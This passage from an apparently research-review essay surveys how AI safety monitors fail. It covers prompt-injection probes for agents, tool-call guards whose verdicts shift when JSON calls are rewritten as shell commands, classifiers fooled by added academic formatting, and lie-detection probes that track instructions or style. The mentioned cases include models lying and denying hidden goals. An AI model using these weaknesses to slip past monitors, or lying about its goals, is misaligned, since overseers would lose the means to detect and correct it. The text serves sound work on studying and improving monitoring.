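An earlier experiment on one web agent produced an even starker result, but it calls for more caution. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 on text injections using four numbers, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probes. One of the four numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. That difference is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every injected one, so it reveals the label by construction, and a deployed monitor would not have it. Kale and Vishwanath's baseline does not use this difference.

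Li, Fan and Zhuang also tested screenshots with malicious banners pasted onto them. A probe separated these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998, but it did not reliably rank them above screenshots with gibberish banners that had the same position, font and number of characters. With 20 test runs, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath used matched pairs both to test the probes and to retrain them. They matched each attack in one particular format with the same point in a clean run, which they call its clean twin. They also made a harmless look-alike of each attack by keeping its formatting and replacing its request. In the banking example, the attack is a block marked as an important message and signed with the user's name, with a request for a transfer to the attacker. The look-alike has the same markers and signature,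 but its message is that a planning meeting has moved to Friday.

The new training data included the clean twins, the look-alikes and every other moment of the clean runs as negatives. It also included the attackers' requests as plain text, labelled as positives, so that the special formatting would not decide the label. The table gives the median share of each test case that the probes flagged at the default threshold of 0.5, in applications used for training. The last two columns use the same classifier, a regularised logistic regression, and differ only in the training data.

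| Test case | Right answer | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text attack | flag | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Clean twin | pass | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | pass | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | pass | 90% | 81% | 33% |

Across the six models, changing the data cut false alarms on clean twins from 41–80% to 4–27%, and on look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%. The look-alikes include sentences such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe was trained on look-alikes, so the improvement on them did not come simply from having seen the same kind of example.

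Each addition mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. Adding only the twins lowered false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only the look-alikes lowered false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left those on twins at 37%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions in the conversation helped much less than adding the twins, with 45% of twins still flagged, so the clean examples had to come from the moments at which attacks occur.

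### What the probe still caught

AUROC in the standard evaluation would not have shown this improvement, because all the probes scored close to 1.00. Kale and Vishwanath instead counted only the attacks that had fooled the agent, and set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications. The retrained probe caught a median of 95% of these attacks, compared with 91% for the same classifier trained on standard data and 79% for the standard probe. Most of the gain over the standard probe therefore came from changing the classifier. The gain from changing the training data was statistically clear for only one of the six models.

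The threshold also affects how many extra results the shortcut sends to the second check. If 1% of tool results contain an attack, the standard probe sends about 315,000 of every million results to the second check at the default threshold, compared with 74,000 for the retrained probe. At the stricter threshold, the figures are 20,000 and 21,000. The stricter threshold hides much of the problem because most clean twins score below it, but the standard probe still flags 22% of look-alikes, compared with 2% for the retrained probe.

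Kale and Vishwanath then trained on two applications and tested on the other two. False alarms stayed low, at 6% for twins and 10% for look-alikes, but the retrained probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of twins, its detection rate ranged from 31% for Qwen3.5-9B to 96% for Qwen3-8B. It clearly beat the standard probe on two models and trailed it slightly on two others.

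The threshold also affected which probe caught more of the attacks that fooled the agent. With the threshold from the training applications, the retrained probe caught 82% and the standard one 80%. With a threshold set on the new application's normal traffic, the retrained probe caught 74% and the standard one 87%. A developer moving the monitor to a new product could therefore detect fewer attacks after switching to the probe with fewer false alarms.

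The retrained probe probably still relies on some shortcuts. The look-alikes in training all used one format, and when harmless notices appeared after a "TODO:" label or a fake system-message marker, the probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. AgentDojo also reuses the same attacker account within an application, so a probe could partly learn the account number. Memorized account numbers can't explain the retrained probe's results in new applications, where the accounts differ and it still ranked attacks above their twins with a median AUROC of 0.92.

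The matched data also helped a filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool result, like the word-count baseline for harm probes. Its false alarm rate on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%. But with the threshold from the training applications, it caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications. None of these tests included an attacker who adapts the injection to the monitor.

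### Guards in the middle of a task

A monitor that judges tool calls has to follow structured data, usually JSON, in which each call is a tool name with labelled arguments. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this task, TraceSafe-Bench. The benchmark was built from successful runs by five models on an existing set of tool-use tasks. For each step, one procedure checked whether a given fault would be plausible there, and another inserted the fault and cut the record off at that point. Fixed code made the structural edits, although a language model sometimes supplied the content. The position and type of each fault were therefore known without a manual search.

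The benchmark has 12 kinds of fault with about 90 records each. Five involve injections or leaked data. The other seven are operational faults, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or adding an argument that nobody requested.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 general language models and 7 specialised guards. Across models, scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.80 with scores on a test of finding unsupported claims in text based on structured data, at 0.63 with scores on a coding test, and at 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. They conclude that skill with structured data limits these guards more than safety training does.

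The correlation alone can't show whether the guards lack the skill to work out what the call does, or might have the skill but use a shortcut, basing their verdicts on a cue such as an unusual field. Either kind of guard would do worse on this benchmark than one that understands the call and judges its effect.

The choice of tests may also partly explain the correlation. More than half of the fault types are inconsistencies between a call, a request and a tool description, so a test of how well a model finds unsupported claims measures a similar ability. Resisting a jailbreak is a different task from recognising another model's bad tool call.

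Two results suggest that parsing is not the only limit. When Qwen3-14B had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", it got 88% of the faulty records right but only 14% of the harmless ones. (The 88% is an average of the 12 category scores, because the published summary column appears to include the harmless records.) When it had to choose between "benign" and four broad kinds of risk, it got 83% of the faulty records and 84% of the harmless ones right. Its skill with JSON was the same in both tests, so its low score on harmless records in the first test must come largely from how it answered the question. Llama Guard 3 8B caught every leak of a user's personal information and 35% of leaked access keys, but at most 7% of any other type of fault. It may never have been trained to treat an invented tool name as a safety matter.

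Chen and colleagues also found that models detected faults best when the faults left visible traces in the JSON, such as an exposed key. A detector trained on these records could learn to rely on such traces, or on the fact that faulty records stop in the middle of a task, if the harmless ones run to completion. A baseline that uses only position and length would be an easy way to check for the second problem.

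### The same action written as a shell command

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested whether format affects a guard's verdict by rewriting JSON tool calls as Python code or shell commands. A program converted each call and then back again to confirm that nothing had been lost, so the correct label stayed the same. Some calls were also given trailing spaces as a control for random changes in the verdict.

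The table shows results on steps from AgentDojo for guards that judge a proposed action.

| Guard | False alarms with JSON | Change with shell form, points | Change in unsafe steps caught, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 |
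| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Four of the five specialised guards relied heavily on the format. TS-Guard, from *ToolSafe*, newly blocked 196 of 868 harmless steps, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.829. The Python form raised its false alarms by about a quarter as much.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it still fits both explanations. TS-Guard may be unable to interpret the shell command and block it by default, or it may have learned to associate shell commands with danger. Prompting a guard to name the tool and arguments in a command before judging it could help show which explanation is right. If the guard names them correctly and still blocks a harmless action, poor parsing is unlikely to be the reason.

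StepGuard may be stable because its training data included different actions in the same context, which resembles training on matched pairs. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that five guards are too few to identify the cause. A forty-line parser that restores the JSON removes the effect entirely for the calls they rewrote, but it would not work for arbitrary code written by an agent.

They also removed the agent's written reason for each action. AgentDoG's false alarms rose by 11.9 points, while Claude's fell by 3.2 points, because the stated reasons in AgentDojo often repeat the injected instruction. A reassuring explanation could also mislead a guard that relies on the agent's stated reasons.

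### A guard for whole plans

Safiron, the guard with the largest change in the table, was designed to judge a complete plan before the agent carries out any of it. In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained it on artificial plans. One language model wrote a harmless plan, and another inserted a risk by changing one action, replacing several, diverting the plan to a new ending, or adding a harmful detour before the original last step. A third discarded incoherent plans.

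They then trained Safiron with examples and reinforcement learning, which gave a reward of 1 for recognising a harmless plan or naming the right kind of risk, 0.5 for detecting a risk but naming the wrong kind, and 0 otherwise.

This design keeps much of the harmless plan's content in the risky version, which should make the topic less useful as a cue. But only the risky plans have gone through the second model. If its edits leave a recognisable style or an abrupt change of direction, Safiron can score well by detecting the edits. The coherence filter should remove the most obvious cases. Harmless edits by the same model would provide matched negatives.

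The shell test did check Safiron for one surface cue, and Safiron performed badly. Adding the changes in the table to its original rates gives about 66% of unsafe steps flagged and 63% of safe ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. However, Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave it single steps through their own adapter, and it caught only 31% of unsafe steps even with JSON. The test shows that Safiron's verdicts depend on format, but it is weak evidence of its accuracy on the plans it was built for. The test also doesn't check whether Safiron detects traces of editing.

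### Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor can also try to predict from the first few steps whether a run will end badly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, trained one using the activations of a separate language model that processes the agent's record. After each step t, the monitor estimates

q_t = P(the run will be unsafe | steps 1 to t)

The training data label only whole runs, so nobody has marked the step at which a run became dangerous. For safe runs, training pushes the score down at every step. For unsafe runs, it gives more weight to later steps and adds the penalty

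max(0, m − ℓ_late + ℓ_early)

where ℓ_early and ℓ_late are scores before conversion to probabilities. With a margin m of 1, a run that scores 0.5 early and 0.8 late has a penalty of 0.7, which disappears once the late score is at least 1 higher than the early one.

The penalty builds in the assumption that danger grows with time. A score that rose with the step number would incur no penalty, although training on safe runs would discourage such a score. If unsafe runs in the data tend to be longer, the step number helps predict danger, and the monitor may give high scores to long but harmless tasks.

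On ATBench, the best version of TRACES scored 82.2 out of 100 for ranking unsafe runs above safe ones before the runs finished. The best competing monitor scored 62.9, and a language model that labeled every run unsafe scored 50. But the two versions of TRACES raised an early alarm in 41% and 47% of unsafe runs, compared with 55% for one version of AgentDoG.

The main comparison includes language models, guards and other monitors, but no baseline that uses only step numbers and text lengths. The ranking results therefore don't rule out the shortcut that Kale and Vishwanath found in injection probes. Fitting their seven-number baseline to the same partial records would show how much of the 82.2 can be achieved without the content. Comparing safe and unsafe runs of similar length at the same step would test whether TRACES detects anything beyond length and position.

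## Lie detectors that respond to role-play and style

Researchers can judge what an agent does by monitoring its tool calls, but this doesn't show whether the agent describes its work honestly. They try to judge honesty with probes on the model's activations, hoping that these differ when the model knowingly says something false. The training examples usually come from telling a model to be honest or dishonest, which changes more than whether the reply is true.

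### Saying something false, lying and deceiving

A statement is false if it does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believes. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, use the definition from the Liars' Bench benchmark, in which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. They take the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Deceiving means causing someone else to believe something false. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define strategic deception as systematic, planned deception meant to advance a hidden goal.

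| Reply | False | Model takes it to be false | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong date, given in good faith | yes | no | no |
| A sales agent's claim that a faulty car is sound | yes | yes | yes |
| A sarcastic remark that nobody has heard of the Mona Lisa | yes | yes | no |
| A true answer that leaves out the car's fault | no | no | yes |

Whether the sarcastic remark is a lie depends on how "asserts" is understood, since a sarcastic speaker doesn't expect to be believed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set intent aside and try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, even if they are actually true.

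Role-play is harder to classify. When a model plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round, the character believes what it says, but the model's ordinary assistant persona would reject it. Researchers who have tested lie detectors on such characters disagree about whether these replies are lies.

### What differs within a training pair

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the common method for training a lie-detecting probe. Experimenters take a factual sentence, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert it as the model's reply to a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which prompt came before the reply. The experimenters discard the activations for the last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether the sentence is true.

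This design keeps the topic and wording of the reply fixed, but the persona still differs, and so does whether the reply fits the instruction. In the original version, all the sentences are true, so the probe's examples of deception are true sentences that follow the deceptive prompt.

Other recipes change other things:

| Training data | What differs within or between pairs |
|---|---|
| One sentence after opposite instructions | persona, obedience to the instruction |
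| The model's own answers to opposite instructions | persona, obedience, falsehood, tone |
| Scenes in which a character has a reason to lie or to be truthful | motive, situation, topic, falsehood |
| True and false answers in the same conversation | falsehood, agreement with facts given earlier |
| True and false facts without a dishonest instruction | falsehood, how likely the model was to give the answer |

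### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight published probes on 15 personas in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three language models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in short sentences, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona whose beliefs contradict the facts. A person checked the answers. Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, because a user receives the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it.

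In the first test, every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false answer followed a persona prompt. A probe could therefore score perfectly by identifying the prompt, as the COVID detectors could by identifying the source of an X-ray. In the second test, both the true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

In a third test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it. The model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe scored (13) and [11]. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones with Llama 3.3 70B.

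| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts plus forced-opposite questions (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| True and false facts, chat format (adapted) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| DolusChat, answers in the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Scenes with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
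| Opposite instructions, main direction of difference | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Opposite instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

The follow-up probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the prompts no longer differed. Pasting one of the answers into an unfamiliar context does not by itself explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant prompt. That control is easy to pass, though, because the true answer then also follows the prompt and is usually more likely.

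In the format test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception had ranked answers backwards in the first test. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that many probes partly track obedience, since a model trained to be honest disobeys its training when it lies. Obedience can't explain every result. The DolusChat probe had the worst score on the format test but the best of any earlier probe under the persona prompt, where the true answer also goes against the instructions. With Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.99 on the format test and two other tests of this kind but only 0.171 under the persona prompt, so some other cue must have misled it.

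The best training data came from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest because it is true, even though it disobeys the instruction.

Removing these questions lowered the score under the persona prompt from 0.976 to 0.885 with Llama and from 0.988 to 0.215 with Gemma 4. The perfect score on the format test is less surprising, because the training data had already separated truth from obedience. On Gemma 3 27B, DolusChat slightly outperformed the new probe under the persona prompt, by 0.934 to 0.900. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 with Gemma 3 on a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The persona-prompt scores are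 averages of separate AUROCs for each persona, so they don't show that one alarm threshold would work for all personas.

### Sarcasm, games and rehearsals

Gupta and colleagues ran the opposite kind of test in June 2026, using replies that had the outward signs of deceit but no intent to deceive. They labelled every reply honest and tested two probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on opposite instructions, and the other on scenes in which a character has a motive to lie.

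| Test | Honest replies flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, reciting a line | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant, probe trained on scenes | 96% |
| Medieval peasant, probe trained on instructions | 4% |
| Visiting alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | under 36% |

In the "wrong answers only" game, the model described the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In the recital test, it played an actor rehearsing the part of a student who gives a false excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The model misled nobody in the conversation in either case.

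Recital and translation both repeat somebody's lie, so the words of the lie alone can't explain why the probes flagged recital much more often. This is possibly because an actor says the line in the first person, while a translator reports it. The probe scores are also averaged over the whole reply, so the neutral commentary in the published translation and paraphrase could dilute the signal from the lie.

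The alien test is weaker evidence that the probes tolerate role-play. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood to detect. A high rate of false alarms at one threshold also doesn't show that the probe scores jokes higher than real lies, because all the scores may have shifted upwards and a higher threshold might still separate the two.

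Whether the alarms on the medieval characters count as errors depends on the definition of honesty. Gupta and colleagues count the peasant's false beliefs as honest, so a 96% alarm rate is a failure. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the same alarms would be correct wherever the peasant contradicted the default assistant. A medical advice company might want those alarms, but a fiction-writing service would find them useless.

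### Training on several styles

If a probe has learned the tone of dishonest answers, varying the tone in training should help. Kumar tested this on Gemma 3 models in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (May 2026). The models answered factual questions under honest and dishonest instructions, and ordinary probes separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk or formal prose. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probes' average AUROC fell to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

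Kumar next added answers in pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles to the training data and tested the probe on Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic answers. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse came from narrow training data.

But on the largest model, most of the rise from 0.485 came with a change of layer. The second experiment used activations from layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the unseen styles, so varied training added only 0.062. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at 0.932.

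Kumar also found that the model had answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the dishonest group's cases, although the prompt told it to lie. On the largest model, the probe separated these correct answers from the honest group with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for the false answers. The probe was evidently detecting the dishonest instruction, or an intention to follow it, whether or not the model lied. Varying the style may have made the probe detect that instruction or intention more robustly without making it detect lies.

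A lie detector that responds only to instructions would be little use against a model that lies without being instructed to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tests this with detectors for the DolusChat data. Overall AUROC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. It ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 for deceptive answers given after an added instruction, but from 0.53 to 0.72 for those given without one. The uninstructed lies barely affected the overall figure because they made up only 9% of deceptive answers for the smaller model and 4% for the larger.

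### One probe for all kinds of deception

Varied training also can't help much if different kinds of deception look different inside the model. In February 2026, Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion, forgery and white lies, and other pairs that varied only the phrasing. They tested the probes built from these pairs with Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets.

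The ordinary probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average to 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 specialised probes separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain is an upper estimate, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe in each case after seeing the results. Some of the gain could be luck, but the probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also generated new test data for each kind of deception, on which the matching probe beat the ordinary one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight. This suggests that knowing the kind of deception in advance helps, though not reliably.

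The largest improvement came on questions from MASK, a benchmark in which models face pressure to contradict what they know. The ordinary probe scored 0.374 there, and a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Reversing the ordinary probe's scores would have given 0.626, so most of the improvement came from no longer ranking the answers backwards.

One example suggests why the ranking was reversed. A prompt instructed the model to protect Boeing's reputation as its spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The ordinary probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify truthful replies as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Its training would encourage this, because true sentences that follow an instruction to deceive are labeled deceptive in the training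 data.

The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction pairs capture an intention to deceive. But the instruction is the only thing that differs within a pair, so its choice would also matter most if the probe had learned to recognise roles or prompts. The ordinary probe also flagged much innocent fiction, which suggests it had not isolated an intention to mislead.

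### What failure on role-play can show

A probe that flags sarcasm may be responding to a spurious cue, such as an exaggerated tone, or it may be tracking a real property other than deception. A model that plays "wrong answers only" says things it takes to be false, and a detector of knowing falsehoods that ignored context would correctly flag them. It would also flag an excuse the model recites, but it might not flag one the model translates, because a translator isn't making the claim. Gupta and colleagues found roughly this pattern, so their false alarms don't by themselves show that the probe relies on a spurious cue.

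The other tests are harder to explain in this way. A detector of knowing falsehoods should rank true answers above false ones when both follow the same persona prompt, but the probe trained on opposite instructions with logistic regression scored 0.438. It should also rank (13) above [11], and the probe failed this format test. An instruction to lie should not affect the detector when the model answers correctly anyway, but it affected Kumar's probes. These results are good evidence that such probes rely partly on the prompt or on whether the model obeys it. The probe trained on scenes comes closer to detecting knowing falsehoods, scoring 0.819 under the persona prompt, but it also failed the format test.

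A more direct test keeps the reply identical and changes only whether the model believes it. Al Zami and colleagues used a part of Liars' Bench in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. With Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials, so a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. They therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, using only replies that read "I do not know the answer."

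Al Zami and colleagues first tried directions that separate deceptive from honest role-play in the model's activations. At the middle layer, these did no better than random directions could on Llama and Qwen and barely better on Gemma, though one was clearly better on Mistral. The directions had mostly tracked the wording of a denial. The researchers then built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, with the same denial after each. It separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so the topic could have helped separate them.

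Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with a larger probe and 163,016 training conversations. Many of these end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply can be "Yes" or "No" whether the earlier answer was true or false, so the same word is sometimes a lie and sometimes the truth. They tested the probe on two models that denied having a particular hidden goal, only one of which had been trained to have it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

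The two models could differ in ways unrelated to lying, but the probe was not trained to tell them apart, so such a difference would affect it only if it happened to resemble dishonesty. In a related test, probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect knowingly false statements, so their probes are not meant to catch a sales agent who gives only true answers but leaves out the car's defect.

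## Checking what an internal feature stands for, and whether it is used

The tests of lie detectors mostly compared scores on different inputs. They showed which replies a probe misclassified, but researchers usually had to guess which internal feature was responsible. A feature-identity audit checks whether a feature behind a judgment matches its label, whether the model uses it, and whether it appears again in other runs and data.

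| Question | Usual test |
|---|---|
| What activates the feature? | Read the texts on which it is most active |
| Does removing it change the judgment? | Set it to zero and measure the output again |
| Does its label survive counterexamples? | Try texts that fit the label in unusual ways, and texts that share only the wording |
| Is it found again? | Repeat the search with another random seed, dataset or model |

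A feature's label can be accurate even if the feature has no effect on the output, and wrong even if the effect is large.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so people can rarely name it. The features of a sparse autoencoder are often easier to name, and their sum approximates the activations at one layer:

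x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations for one token, each v is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is that feature's activity, which is zero or positive. The constant b is the same for every token, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 768 activations per token at each layer, and one widely used autoencoder represents them with 24,576 features.

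In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the reconstruction without ε. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most features at zero for any given token. Neither term refers to meaning. People or language models name the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is most active.

Pushing features towards zero during training can make these names misleading. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so activating both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature is redundant. Training therefore favours one feature for pigs and another for all mammals except pigs. Someone reading the examples that activate the second feature most strongly would label it "mammal" and miss the exception. A feature labelled "weapons" in a safety predictor could likewise fail to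 activate for one kind of weapon, so an audit also needs to look for examples that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

### A formatting feature in a bioweapons classifier

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. Among the features with the largest weights, they often found one for academic formatting instructions, such as a word count or italic headings. The classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. In three of their synthetic datasets, the feature was active in 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless.

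Removing the feature and retraining the classifier lowered its performance on most of the datasets. Removing a shortcut should lower the score on test data that contain the same cue, so the drop was consistent with a spurious correlation that several datasets shared. A developer who judged the change by those scores would have put the feature back.

Bricken and colleagues then added formatting text of this kind to harmful prompts. The classifier labelled almost all of them harmless, and so did a second classifier trained on the raw activations. The named feature had thus helped them find a weakness in the second classifier, which has no interpretable features of its own. Phrases they found by inspecting the raw activations were much less effective. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

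### SHIFT, a repair that relies on a person's judgment

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned this kind of inspection into a repair procedure called SHIFT. They tested it on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly, as the source of an X-ray did in the COVID datasets. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained a linear classifier on each model's activations.

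The first step ranks features by their causal effect on the classifier. For a feature with activity a, the effect is

effect = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

where m is the negative log of the probability given to the correct label. A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the simplest version of the method estimates the effect from the slope:

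effect ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

If a feature has an activity of 3 and the slope is −0.2, removing the feature should raise m by about 0.6. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope at ten points between full activity and zero.

This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. In the second step, Marks and colleagues read examples for each feature and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies, and set all the irrelevant features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

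The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means the answer did not depend on gender. The worst-group columns give the lowest profession accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
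|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

After retraining, the repaired classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, even though their training data included no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which features were removed.

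Retraining could have brought the shortcut back, because gender still predicted every label in the training set. The gender figures stayed near 50%, so the remaining activations evidently made profession easier to use than gender. They may still have contained some information about gender that the classifier did not use.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for cases where nobody knows the unintended cue in advance, but in this experiment they chose the cue and marked the features themselves, so they knew what to look for. Someone auditing a lie detector would have to decide whether a feature for theatrical speech is relevant to lying, which is much harder than deciding whether a pronoun is relevant to nursing.

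### Scoring the repair

Karvonen and colleagues turned the test into a benchmark for autoencoders, with the score

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the features are removed, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label. A score of 0 means removal did not improve accuracy, and 1 means it closed the whole gap to A_oracle. Using the table's values, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

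A high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. In another run, Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to pick the 55 Pythia features that contributed most to the reliance on gender. Removing them also gave 88.5% accuracy, so the score was again 0.86, but accuracy on the worst group was 62.9% instead of 76.0%.

The benchmark also picks features with the help of a probe trained to predict gender, instead of having a person choose them. It therefore requires labels for the unwanted cue, which SHIFT was designed to do without. A high score shows that an autoencoder separates gender from profession, but not that a person could have found the problem by inspecting the features.

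### Deleting the pronouns works too

A later critique of SHIFT argued that the biographies were too easy a test. It repeated the Pythia experiment but removed only the 10 marked features that come directly after the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but has not yet combined it with its context. Accuracy was 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing the other 45 features instead gave 84% and 58.5%, so most of the benefit came from features for individual words.

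They then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training, without changing the features. A probe on an early layer reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. A probe on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used reached 86.5% with the same deletion.

The critics argue that an autoencoder that detected only specific words would have passed this test, and that a developer can remove specific words with a text filter. They don't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. It would be more useful where filtering out a list of words wouldn't work, as with the format-following shortcut in lie detectors, since no particular word marks a reply as obedient. The critics suggest testing whether SHIFT can improve a deception probe.

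### A striking feature that failed its controls

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined features that accompany errors in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts with varied names, places and objects. They then searched one layer's 24,576 features for any that were more active when the model failed.

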